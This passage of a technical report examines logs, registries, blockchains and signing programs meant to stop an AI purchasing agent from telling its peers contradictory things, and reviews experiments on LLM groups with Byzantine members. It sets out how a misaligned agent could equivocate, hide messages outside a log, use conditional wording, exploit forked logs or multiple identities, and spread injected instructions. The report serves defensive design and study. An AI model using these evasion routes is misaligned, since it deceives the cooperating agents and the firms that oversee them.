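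None of these cases involved an attacker with a large share of the computing power. When Tomescu and Devadas published Catena, they said that nobody had observed a malicious six-block branch on Bitcoin, and they left attackers that strong out of their threat model. Smaller chains are easier to overpower. In August 2020 attackers replaced thousands of blocks on Ethereum Classic, a minor offshoot of Ethereum that used mining. A firm that anchors to an obscure chain to save a few cents loses much of the protection that anchoring can provide.

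Bitcoin's security may also become more expensive. Fees make up less than 1% of miners' income, according to EconoTimes, and nearly all the rest comes from new coins. Anyone who anchors a log therefore benefits from security that the currency's holders pay for. The number of new coins per block will halve in about April 2028, 品傳媒 reports. Unless fees or the price of bitcoin rise enough to compensate, some miners may then switch off their machines, which would make it cheaper to assemble a majority of mining power.

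Miners can censor a log even if they can't rewrite it. Everyone can see which output S has to spend next, so miners who want to silence S can leave out any transaction that spends it. One honest miner is enough to get the transaction into a block, unless the others refuse to build on that block. A design by Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, hides the next output until S uses it, but needs two transactions per statement instead of one.

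Stealing the key that spends the log's coins does less harm than stealing an ordinary signing key. The thief can make statements in S's name, take the coins, or end the log by spending the output in the wrong format. S's firm would then have to start a new log and send the other firms a new genesis transaction. But the thief can't tell B and C different things, because the key doesn't allow anyone to spend an output twice. The same holds if somebody learns to forge Bitcoin's signatures, whereas someone who can forge witnesses' cosignatures can show each reader a different tree.

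S can also stay silent or withhold its latest transaction. The light client cannot find that transaction on its own, so it would continue to treat statement 6 as the latest. A full node that watches for a transaction spending S's output would see it immediately, which is another reason for each firm to run one.

### Whether a chain removes the need to choose witnesses

Tomescu and Devadas argue that Bitcoin can act as a single witness for everyone. A group that uses cosigning has to find trustworthy organizations, obtain their keys and keep out impostors. Bitcoin is already running, anyone may join it, and it holds no secret that an attacker could steal to make it equivocate. The argument is convincing about recruitment. The public witness network still consisted largely of test and staging machines in 2026, whereas the five firms could start a Catena log the same day.

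The firms would still have to decide whom to trust in other ways. They would have to choose a chain, distribute the right genesis transaction and find honest sources of headers. They would also depend on mining pools, in which many miners combine their computing power under one operator. Catena assumes that S can't collude with large miners, but the firms have no say in who those miners are. They couldn't remove a dishonest mining pool from Bitcoin the way they could remove a dishonest witness from their list.

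A voting chain differs even less from cosigning, because validators' votes are in effect cosignatures from a very large group that anyone can join by making a deposit. An isolated agent can check those votes offline, as it can check cosignatures, but only if it knows who the current validators are. Tomescu and Devadas noted that Ethereum's plans for voting required clients that had been offline too long to get the list of validators from a source outside the chain, which means those clients still have to choose whom to trust.

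Witnesses are faster than Bitcoin, since collecting cosignatures takes about a second and six blocks take an hour. Fast voting chains remove most of that advantage, if the firms accept their lower safety threshold and shorter record. An attacker with stolen or forged keys can defeat the witnesses, but would need a large enough share of computing power or stake to defeat the chain. If the agents' log collects cosignatures for every tree head and anchors one tree head each hour, an operator that has corrupted enough witnesses can show B and C different trees only until they check the next anchor.

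## Logs being built for AI agents, and what they record

Since 2025, several projects have applied transparency logs and blockchains to AI agents, and in June 2026 the IETF published a general standard for logs of signed statements, so the five firms wouldn't have to invent a log for their agents. But most of the systems built for agents record who an agent is or what it has done, while B and C need a record of what S told each of them.

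### What a shared log should hold

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, studied this problem for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, consider agents from different organizations that work under shared rules, as the purchasing agents do. Each organization logs its own agents' activity, but when something goes wrong, nobody can join those records into one account. They recommend three remedies:

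- an identity system that links each agent to an organization or person that any counterparty can verify;
- a shared log that participants can check for tampering by a counterparty;
- records in which each organization signs what its own agents did.

They note that signing a record shows only that the organization vouched for it, not that the action happened. S's owner could sign a record stating that S told C "approved", and C could refute this only with a message signed by S that reads "rejected".

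Checking for tampering doesn't rule out a split view either.

For transactions, Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents confirm the terms in a structured form before committing, and that the people behind them get a cooling-off period. That period would also give B and C time to compare S's statements before B's order becomes binding.

### Signed statements and receipts

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out the IETF's standard, known as SCITT. An issuer signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, applies its own rules about what to accept, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof. The issuer attaches the receipt to the statement, and recipients can verify the receipt without contacting the service.

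The IETF designed SCITT for software supply chains, where a statement might list a program's components or report a security test. But the format accepts any content, including the hash of a document that the issuer wants to keep private.

The standard requires that a service's log never fork, but lets each service choose the method, such as trusted hardware, consensus protocols or cryptographic evidence. C therefore can't tell from a receipt whether anyone is checking the service for split views. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that issuers can register false statements, so registration proves only who issued a statement.

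### A registry of names, keys and versions

Agent Name Service v2, or ANS, uses a SCITT log to record agents' identities. In *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) give the example of a payment agent that has to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. The payment agent has to check whether the invoicing agent belongs to the supplier or to an impostor with a similar web address, and whether the supplier has changed the invoicing agent's software since its last audit.

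If S's owner registered S, the process would work like this:

1. The owner submits S's domain name, version number and network address, and requests a certificate for S's key.
2. A registration authority checks that the owner controls the domain.
3. The authority obtains an ordinary website certificate for the domain, unless the owner already has one. It also obtains an identity certificate from a private certificate authority. This ties S's key to a name that includes the version, such as ans://v1.0.0.buyer.example.com.
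4. The authority signs a record of the registration, and the log's operator adds it to the log.
5. The owner publishes DNS records that point to S's log entry and contain the website certificate's fingerprint.

Each new version of S needs a new registration and a new identity certificate. The log also records renewals, revocations and expired registrations. The design aims to add events in a median time of less than half a second.

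Other agents choose how thoroughly to check S. A Bronze check covers only the website certificate. Silver also compares the certificate's fingerprint with the one in DNS, which requires the domain to use signed DNS records. Gold adds an inclusion proof from the log. If the log is unreachable, the client falls back to Silver and records the downgrade.

Suppose B and C both perform Gold checks on S. S then uses its certified key to sign "approved" for B and "rejected" for C. All the checks succeed, because the log contains S's name, key and version but neither of its statements.

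The registry does make the evidence more useful. A longer design document, *Agent Name Service*, requires agents to sign the content of each transaction, so once B and C compare their messages, they can prove which registered agent contradicted itself and which domain it belongs to. But this proof wouldn't get S removed from the registry, because the registration authority doesn't judge behavior. The design leaves that to separate services that score agents' reputations.

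The version number is weaker evidence because, according to the same document, it is a label the owner supplies, and nothing ties it to the running code. Owners should register again when they change the model's weights, prompts or tool permissions, but the protocol can't force them to. If S became misaligned after an unregistered model update, the log would still show the old version.

### Checking the registry for split views

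The ANS draft's security section lists three defenses against an attacker who alters or deletes old log entries: consistency proofs, a signing key kept off the log's own server, and root hashes published on a public ledger. The section doesn't mention an operator that shows different trees to different readers or call for witnesses to cosign tree heads.

This matters because B and C must agree on which key is S's before they can conclude that S contradicted itself. The draft allows one company to run the registration authority, the private certificate authority and the log. That company could issue a second certificate in S's name and show the matching log entry only to C. Whoever held the false key could then send C "rejected", and B and C would seem to have proof against an innocent S.

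S's owner has one defense against this. It can publish the fingerprint of S's real identity certificate in a DNS record that the registration authority isn't allowed to write. C would find the mismatch if it checked that record.

Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees fail if the registration authority and the log's operator collude. Their main remedies are to let different organizations run the authority and the log, and to publish the log's root hashes on a ledger.

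Snitker's *HCS-27 Standard* proposes a format for posting a log's size and root hash to Hedera, a public ledger that timestamps messages and puts them in a single order within each topic. The log's operator might post every five minutes, each time including the size and root hash from the previous post. Readers reject a post if the log has shrunk or if the previous values don't match the last post they accepted. So if the operator publishes two different successors to the same post, readers all accept whichever came first.

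The operator could still create two topics and send different agents to each. Snitker therefore advises auditors to settle on one topic for each log. As with any anchored log, readers also need consistency proofs between posts. The operator must be able to supply these proofs, but auditors are only advised to check them.

A bigger problem is that agents may never check the ledger. The ANS draft's most thorough procedure ends after the client checks the signed tree head and S's latest log entry, and HCS-27 makes comparing the tree head with the ledger optional. C could discover a false tree within about five minutes by making that comparison, but publishing the root hashes gives C no protection if it skips this step.

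Both proposals are at an early stage. The ANS draft expired on October 15, 2026. GoDaddy, which employs one of its authors, had started an open-source reference implementation in May, according to Ecosyste.ms. Hashgraph Online's *HCS-27* is also a draft, and it offers software for Go but not yet for TypeScript.

### A registry on Ethereum

ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for agent registries, is already in use. People from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025, according to Singh (2026), and *Agent Name Service* says it launched on Ethereum's main network in January 2026. The standard defines three registries, which record an agent's identity, feedback from its clients, and whether independent validators have checked its work. According to Ethereum's specification, validators might repeat the work or rely on cryptographic proofs.

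Because the registration is on the blockchain, nobody can show B and C different owners for S unless they defeat Ethereum's finality or cut one of the agents off from the real chain. But the registration only links to a file that lists S's network addresses. If the file is on an ordinary web server, whoever runs the server can give B and C different versions.

S's statements are also outside the chain, since the proposal's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, leaves application-specific logic to other software. The registry won't help B discover the contradiction, but once B does, it can leave negative feedback, which may warn S's future customers.

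### A log of one agent's actions

PunkGo records what agents do on their owner's computer. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) argues that people have a right to a verifiable record of every action that AI agents take on their hardware. Zhang notes that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but assumes that a central provider controls the log. An agent on a personal computer may have no such provider.

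In PunkGo, an agent submits its actions to a small trusted program called the kernel. The kernel checks that the agent has permission and hasn't used up its budget, and can hold a risky action until a person approves it. It then records the action in a Merkle tree. In Zhang's tests, the kernel handled about 400 actions a second with a median delay of less than 1.3 milliseconds. With 10,000 entries in the log, an inclusion proof was 448 bytes, or 14 hashes.

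If S sent its messages through PunkGo, the log would record that S told B "approved" and C "rejected", and S couldn't remove either entry. The owner could use ordinary code to look for such contradictions and receive an alert almost immediately. B and C would still rely on the owner to tell them about the contradiction.

PunkGo offers much less protection if the owner is dishonest. Zhang's security guarantees don't hold against anyone with full control of the computer, who could stop the kernel, edit the stored records and rebuild the tree. The owner could also show different versions of the log to different auditors. Zhang writes that detecting this requires outsiders to compare root hashes, which PunkGo doesn't yet arrange.

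PunkGo's tree heads use the same format as the public witnesses described earlier, so adding cosignatures would probably take little work. Cosignatures would stop the owner from rewriting old entries, but the owner could still run S outside PunkGo and leave no record.

### A log of messages without their content

INK, a protocol for communication between agents, has a witness service that addresses a problem much closer to S's two statements. According to Tulpa's *Witness Service*, every INK agent keeps a hash chain of its own activity, as in PeerReview. To catch an agent that keeps two chains, both parties to a message submit signed records of it to the witness service, which puts them in a single public Merkle tree. Tulpa calls the service a witness, but the service runs its own log and doesn't cosign anyone else's.

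Each record contains the agent's identifier, a sequence number, the hash of the agent's previous record, the message's identifier and the counterparty. The service accepts S's record 42 only if it follows record 41 and contains record 41's hash. So S can't get two different records numbered 42 into an honest service's log.

However, the records don't include the contents of the messages. S can tell B "approved" and log the message as record 42, then tell C "rejected" and log that as record 43. The two records form a valid chain. B can't look up record 43, because the service answers queries about a message only from its sender and recipient. Even if B could see that record, B would learn only that S had written to C.

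A small change would fix this. Each record could include the statement's number and a randomized hash of its text, like the log entries proposed earlier, and the service could let the whole group read these records. B and C would then see two different hashes for statement 7. They would also have to ignore any message without a logged record.

The service could also show B and C different trees. It signs the tree's size and root in the receipt it returns for each new record, so B and C can compare receipts as they would tree heads. Its public page also gives the current size and root, but in unsigned plain text, so two conflicting copies of the page wouldn't prove anything. Tulpa also suggests submitting important records to several independent services.

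The firms would give up some privacy. Tulpa warns that outsiders can see when new records arrive and may be able to infer who is talking to whom and how often.

The table compares the systems as of December 2026. HCS-27 is part of the entry for ANS because it only publishes another log's root hashes.

| System | What it logs | Who runs the log | Who checks for split views | S's second statement 7 | Status |
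|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCITT | Any signed statement | Any organization | Depends on the service | Accepted as an update by default | Published standard |
| ANS v2 | Names, keys and declared versions | The registration authority or another operator | Clients that choose to consult the ledger | Not logged | Expired draft with a reference implementation |
| ERC-8004 | Identities, feedback and validation results | Ethereum's validators | The blockchain's own rules prevent them | Not logged | Deployed |
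| PunkGo | One agent's actions | The agent's owner | Nobody yet | Logged as another action | Prototype |
| INK witness | Details of messages, without their text | Tulpa | Agents that compare receipts | Logged without its content | Deployed, according to Tulpa |

### Making a service refuse the second statement

SCITT would need the fewest changes to stop S. By default, it lets an issuer follow one statement with another on the same subject, because a company may find a flaw in software it had called safe. The service would therefore treat "rejected" as an update to "approved". But a service can check the current state of its log before accepting a statement. The firms could have S put each statement's number in the signed header, where the service can read it, and configure the service to refuse a second statement with the same issuer and number. SCITT services must log their own rules, so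 an auditor can repeat the checks later.

B and C would have to reject any statement that lacks a receipt. Birkholz and colleagues give the same advice, because issuers can register some statements and withhold others. All five agents would also need to use the same service. SCITT allows many independent services, so S could register "approved" with one and "rejected" with another, and get valid receipts from both even if both were honest. The chosen service could also fork its own log, so the firms would have to add cosigning witnesses or anchor its root hashes.

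The firms should also decide in advance what happens if someone steals the service's signing key. The standard allows the service to roll back its log to a point before the theft and continue with a new key. If S registered "approved" after the theft, the rollback would erase that entry, and S could then register "rejected" as statement 7. To prevent this, the purchasing agents could start a new series of numbers after any rollback and have a person review every order that relied on an erased entry.

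## What non-equivocation would change for a group of AI agents

Broadcast protocols, logs and blockchains can ensure that B and C receive the same statement 7, but B and C still have to decide what to do with it. Experiments suggest that groups of language models are bad at making such decisions together. In the experiment closest to the purchasing agents' situation, Byzantine agents couldn't equivocate, and most groups failed to agree even when all members were honest.

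### Agreement when nobody can equivocate

In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), groups of agents tried to agree on a number between 0 and 50. Each honest agent started with a random number and had no reason to prefer one result to another. In every round, each agent sent all the others a proposal with a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A result was valid only if all the honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

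The simulator delivered every message on time. Byzantine agents could propose any number and argue for it, but they had to send everyone the same message and couldn't pose as somebody else.

In 600 runs without Byzantine agents, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. Warning the agents that some of them might be Byzantine also lowered the success rate. Qwen3-14B reached valid agreement in 59.1% of runs with that warning, compared with 75.4% when the prompt didn't mention Byzantine agents.

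Berdoz and colleagues then placed one to four Byzantine agents beside eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, with 25 runs per setup. Even one Byzantine agent sharply reduced the success rate. Most failed runs hit the time limit, and groups rarely settled on an invalid number. The rules may partly explain the timeouts. The prompt told Byzantine agents that they would win if time ran out, and with four of them in a group of twelve, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop, so a single hesitant agent could keep the game going.

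These results don't show that non-equivocation is useless, because Berdoz and colleagues didn't run a version in which agents could equivocate, so we can't tell how much worse the groups would have done. The models also had to improvise a way of agreeing, without a proven protocol. Since every agent saw the same proposals, a few lines of code could have ended the game in one round. Everyone could have adopted the lowest starting number if there were no Byzantine agents, or the sixth-lowest if four of the twelve agents were Byzantine, since the sixth-lowest can't lie outside the range of the honest proposals. The result would be invalid if that number came from a Byzantine agent, but no protocol can rule this out when all the proposals differ, because a Byzantine agent can pick a number and otherwise behave honestly.

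A shared channel makes agreement easy for a simple program, but models may still fail if they have to work out how to use it themselves. Berdoz and colleagues tested only one Byzantine strategy and two sizes of one model family. Today's strongest models may do better.

### Newer experiments

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, added some of the missing code. They ran a similar game with 15 honest agents, who only had to end with the same number to succeed. Before an agent saw the latest proposals, a filter removed a few of the highest and lowest. With two Byzantine agents, the filter raised the number of successful runs from one in ten to all ten. With four, it raised the number from three to ten, and with none, from six to ten. However, the Byzantine agents in these tests pushed toward extreme values, which the filter is designed to remove. Anand and Pappas acknowledge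 that an attacker who proposed more ordinary numbers could evade it.

Lee and colleagues count an agent that tells its neighbors different things as Byzantine, but they tested only agents that give wrong answers while claiming complete confidence. In one test, four honest GPT-5.6-sol agents and three adversarial ones discussed competition mathematics problems. The honest agents got every problem right before the discussion. Their accuracy fell to 10% when they used an earlier method that relies on each agent's stated confidence. It fell only to 93% with the method Lee and colleagues propose, in which each agent scores its peers' answers itself and discards the worst.

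Those agents could check a proposed answer by working through the problem. B and C can't work out for themselves what S decided on behalf of the group, so they depend much more on S telling everyone the same thing.

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) presents a design that takes equivocation into account. In the systems it studies, each agent does part of a task and passes the rest to another agent of its choice. A malicious agent can fork the task by sending different continuations to two colleagues. Each message carries the task's identifier, a step number, a hash of the previous message and the sender's signature, so two different messages from one agent for the same step prove that it equivocated. To find forks that somebody later abandoned, an auditor asks every agent for the histories it has seen. This exposes any fork that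 reached an honest agent but doesn't prevent forking.

A second part of the audit uses a language model to look for agents that follow the protocol but sabotage the task. In tests with gpt-6.1-sol and Qwen3.8-27B, the auditor identified the culprit in 98% of attacks. But the prompt told the model that an attack had happened and that at most one agent was responsible, so this figure doesn't show how often it would accuse an agent after an honest run. The thirteen attacks Laws and colleagues catalog also don't include forking.

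The board game Diplomacy gives models more opportunity to tell people different things. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) explains that players negotiate privately in pairs and that their promises aren't binding. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had language models play the game and measured how many promises they broke. Counting broken promises shows whether a model keeps its word, but not whether it promised incompatible things to two players. Unlike S with its colleagues, Diplomacy players also have no duty to tell everyone the same thing.

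A direct test would run the same group twice, letting S send different messages to different agents in only one of the runs. None of these experiments did that, so the case for non-equivocation among AI agents still rests mainly on the proofs, including the one showing that it lets five agents withstand two Byzantine members.

### What to leave to ordinary code

The proofs assume that honest agents follow the protocol exactly, which ordinary code can do far more reliably than a language model. S's model should therefore decide only a statement's content, such as the supplier's name, the verdict and the reasons. Code should then give the statement the next number, save the exact text, sign it, log it and send identical copies to all four colleagues. B's code should check the signature, the number and any proofs before B's model reads the statement.

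*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) used a similar division in some of its experiments. The models chose which facts to send by naming their identifiers, and a relay program copied the values into the messages, so a model could leave out a fact but couldn't misquote one.

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) gives the agent's signing keys to a separate program, the signer, which signs the agent's messages and records its tool calls in a log that the agent can't write to. When an agent claims that a test passed or that a person approved a refund, it has to attach the matching log entry. The recipient's software marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed, and never accepts the agent's own report as proof. In an experiment with 712 false messages, this system accepted ten, while Agent2Agent, a common messaging protocol without such checks, accepted all 712. The ten messages cited tests that had passed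 before a later change made them fail.

The signer Ghosh describes doesn't stop equivocation, because it signs whatever message the agent writes. To stop it, the signer would also have to store the text it signed under each number and refuse to sign a different text under the same number. S could then never get a valid signature on "rejected" under the number it had used for "approved", which is the same guarantee the trusted chip gives.

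This signer would defend against a misaligned model whose owner is honest, and the owner could easily install it today without involving the other firms. But the other firms can't see what runs on the owner's machine, and a dishonest owner could remove the rule or sign the second statement by hand. A log with outside witnesses protects B and C against the owner as well as the model. Using both makes sense, because the signer stops most contradictions before they reach the log.

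The models still have to make judgments that no proof covers. S's model has to decide whether supplier X is any good, and B's model whether S's reasons are convincing. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a trusted program that signs a hash of each output, but warns that a signature can't establish that the output was benign.

An agent's answer may also change during a discussion. If S supports X in round 1 and opposes it in round 2, it hasn't equivocated as long as it sends every agent the same message in each round. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) describes Aegean, a protocol for this situation that finalizes a result only when the agents' answers have stayed stable and a quorum supports it. Code can apply such a rule without understanding the reasoning behind the answers.

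### The same lie for everyone

A Byzantine agent can do a lot of damage without contradicting itself. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), four language models play a game in which each chooses to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four hunt the stag, each earns 10 points. A player who hunts a hare always earns 3, and a player who hunts the stag without everyone's help earns nothing. Before choosing, each player broadcasts one word to the group.

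Without a Byzantine player, all four players hunted the stag in 77% of rounds. El Mir and colleagues then made one player always announce "stag" and hunt a hare, so the group could no longer succeed, since success required all four. The other players' written reasoning showed that they noticed the betrayal, yet they still chose the stag 43% of the time in the second round and 38% in the fifth, which earned them nothing. If the purchasing agents obtain proof that S has contradicted itself, code, not their models, should stop accepting S's key and alert a person at each firm.

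Byzantine agents can also corrupt a vote without equivocating. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, built a voting protocol on reliable broadcast, so all honest agents saw the same votes, and then found a way to attack it. Suppose eight honest agents are judging whether the evidence supports a claim. Five say it is insufficient and three say it supports the claim. Two Byzantine agents vote with the minority, making a five-to-five tie. The protocol's published rule was to break ties in favor of "support", so it certified the verdict that most honest agents had rejected. Xu and colleagues fixed this by refusing to certify ties, which reduced the share of rounds that reached a decision by at most two percentage points.

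In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), the simulated attackers included evaluators that gave full marks to their accomplices' answers and zero to everyone else's. These evaluators could show every agent the same scores and still favor their accomplices.

### Many names, and copies of one model

Non-equivocation applies to each identity separately. If S's owner also secretly controls D and E, S can say "approved" while D and E say "rejected", and none of them has contradicted itself. The group then has three Byzantine members, one more than f allows. A log records which key signed a statement, but not who controls it. The firms have to establish this another way, such as through contracts with known companies. Proof that an agent controls a domain name isn't enough, because one company can register many domains.

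Honest agents may also fail together. Suppose each of the five has a 5% chance of falling for a certain trick. Three or more fall for it about 0.12% of the time if they fail independently, but 5% of the time if they all run the same model and always fail together. The protocol doesn't detect this, because nobody has sent conflicting messages. A shared channel may make matters worse, because it guarantees that a malicious instruction hidden in one of S's statements reaches every copy of the model.

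El Mir and colleagues found that models from different families reacted differently to the Byzantine player. Mixtral permanently stopped choosing the stag in nearly every trial, while Qwen usually kept trying. GPT-4o permanently stopped in all 27 trials in groups of four, but in only 10 of 27 in groups of five or six. Using several model families therefore probably reduces the risk that agents fail at the same time, but the firms shouldn't treat each family's behavior as fixed or assume that different families fail independently.

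### Messages outside the channel

S can log "approved" as statement 7, then privately tell C that plans have changed without logging that message. *AIREP* (2026), a protocol for keeping evidence of AI systems' decisions, points out that a missing receipt doesn't prove that no message was delivered. An auditor who finds only one statement 7 can't conclude that S told C nothing else.

C's software can limit the damage by checking actions as well as messages. It could release an order only if the order cites a logged statement that passed every check. S then couldn't use a private message to make C buy from an unapproved supplier. But S could still persuade C's model to do nothing, and the software can't easily check whether there is a good reason for the inaction.

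### Identical words, different meanings

All five agents could receive this text as statement 7: "If you are agent B, treat supplier X as approved. Otherwise, treat it as rejected." Every copy is identical and every proof is correct, but B and C act differently. S could get the same effect less obviously with vague wording that B's and C's models are likely to interpret differently.

Even ordinary programs can interpret the same text differently. Ghosh's example is the internet address 0127.0.0.1, which some software reads as 127.0.0.1 and other software as 87.0.0.1. PCM treats a claim as unproven if different verifiers might interpret it differently.

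S can also spread a contradiction over two statements. For example, statement 7 could be "supplier X approved" and statement 8 "place no orders with firms under investigation", when X is one of those firms. Both statements are valid because their numbers differ. They can cause confusion even if every agent receives both.

Fixed fields would help with all of these problems. The agents could require every decision to name one supplier by its registration number, give a verdict of "approved" or "rejected", and state when the verdict expires. A later decision about the same supplier would have to cite the earlier one and withdraw it. Code could then find contradictions without interpreting prose, and reject conditional verdicts like the one above.

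*ECO/CPO-DAG* (Cochinescu, 2026) proposes such checks for supply chains. Companies publish signed claims about goods, and software compares claims about the same item. Under the protocol's rules, an item can't be in two places at once, and a company can't produce more than its own records of materials allow. If two companies disagree, the protocol records the conflict but doesn't try to determine which one lied. If a company's false claims are consistent, they don't trigger any rule.

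Free text is much harder to check. Xu and colleagues tried to identify agents that voted the same way as the honest ones but gave corrupted reasons. A filter that compared the meanings of the explanations didn't work, because the honest explanations differed more from each other than from the corrupted ones. A stricter output format reduced the variation among honest agents twenty-fold, which made the attacks stand out. The purchasing agents should therefore put everything they act on into fixed fields and treat the accompanying prose as advice.

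### When the threat of detection is enough

A mechanism that only exposes equivocation protects B and C in advance only if S or its owner expects to lose by cheating. Suppose the owner would gain g by having S send contradictory statements, but would lose its deposit L if anybody proved the contradiction, which happens with probability p. Cochinescu distinguishes two cases.

If detection also reverses the gain, the owner's average profit from cheating is (1 − p)g − pL. The deposit deters cheating if

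L > g(1 − p)/p.

If the owner keeps the gain even after somebody detects the fraud, the average profit is g − pL, and the deposit has to satisfy

L > g/p.

Suppose S's owner would gain $50,000 by steering an order to supplier X. B can cancel a reversible purchase before X ships the parts, but can't recover an irreversible payment after sending it.

| Chance of detection | Deposit needed for a reversible purchase | Deposit needed for an irreversible payment |
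|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| 90% | $5,556 | $55,556 |
| 99% | $505 | $50,505 |

Better detection makes much more difference to the reversible purchase than to the payment. Even if detection is certain, the deposit for an irreversible payment has to be at least as large as the gain. For the purchase, p is the chance that somebody finds the contradiction before B's right to cancel expires. If B has a day to cancel, a log that the agents compare every hour could be enough, but if they compare it only after that day, the purchase is as irreversible as the payment.

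The formulas also assume that the owner can't escape the penalty. If it can abandon S's key and return under a new name, it risks only its deposit, or almost nothing if there is no deposit. A firm with a long record under one name has more to lose, because customers may leave when they see the proof.

A bigger difficulty is that the deposit belongs to the owner, while the decision to cheat may come from the model. A misaligned S may not care about its owner's money, so the threat of losing it may have no effect. An honest owner isn't weighing g against L, because it doesn't expect to gain from the fraud. For such an owner, the deposit works more like an insurance excess, giving the owner a reason to supervise S and to install a signer that refuses to sign contradictory statements. The case for deterrence is therefore stronger for dishonest firms than for misaligned models.

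Automatic penalties can also hit innocent firms. Cochinescu warns that someone who steals a firm's key can sign contradictory claims in its name and cost it its deposit. An honest agent restored from an old backup could also sign contradictory claims by accident. Before agreeing to large deposits, each firm needs to protect its key and its record of signed statements.

### What the record costs the group

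A shared record may reveal information the firms would rather keep private, such as which suppliers they are considering. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) recommends keeping sensitive messages, approvals and tool results off the blockchain and anchoring only their hashes. A matching hash doesn't show who was entitled to approve the decision. It also can't be checked without the original, so B and C must each keep the full text of statement 7 and the random string hashed with it.

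This may conflict with rules about deleting data. Xu and colleagues considered an auditor who no longer has the agents' texts and must judge from the committed record whether a later summary is faithful to them. With an ordinary hash, the auditor could only guess. They also tried a fingerprint designed to be similar for texts with similar meanings, which scored 0.741 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But if an auditor can learn something about the meaning from the fingerprint, a competitor who sees it probably can too.

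Misaligned agents could also use a reliable shared record to coordinate, so the group needs to watch for suspicious patterns as well as contradictions.

Someone has to pay for this monitoring. Cochinescu points out that everyone benefits when one observer finds a contradiction, but only the first to report it earns a reward. Each firm may therefore leave the work to the others. If five firms each check an independent random sample and each has a 50% chance of finding a given contradiction, together they find 97% of them. If they all run the same program on the same sample, they all find or all miss the same contradictions, so the figure stays at 50%. An observer can find a contradiction only if it can see both statements, so hiding the contents from outsiders reduces the number of useful observers. The five purchasing agents can avoid this problem by having code at each firm check every entry,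 but a marketplace with millions of agents would have to sample, and would need some way to pay for it.
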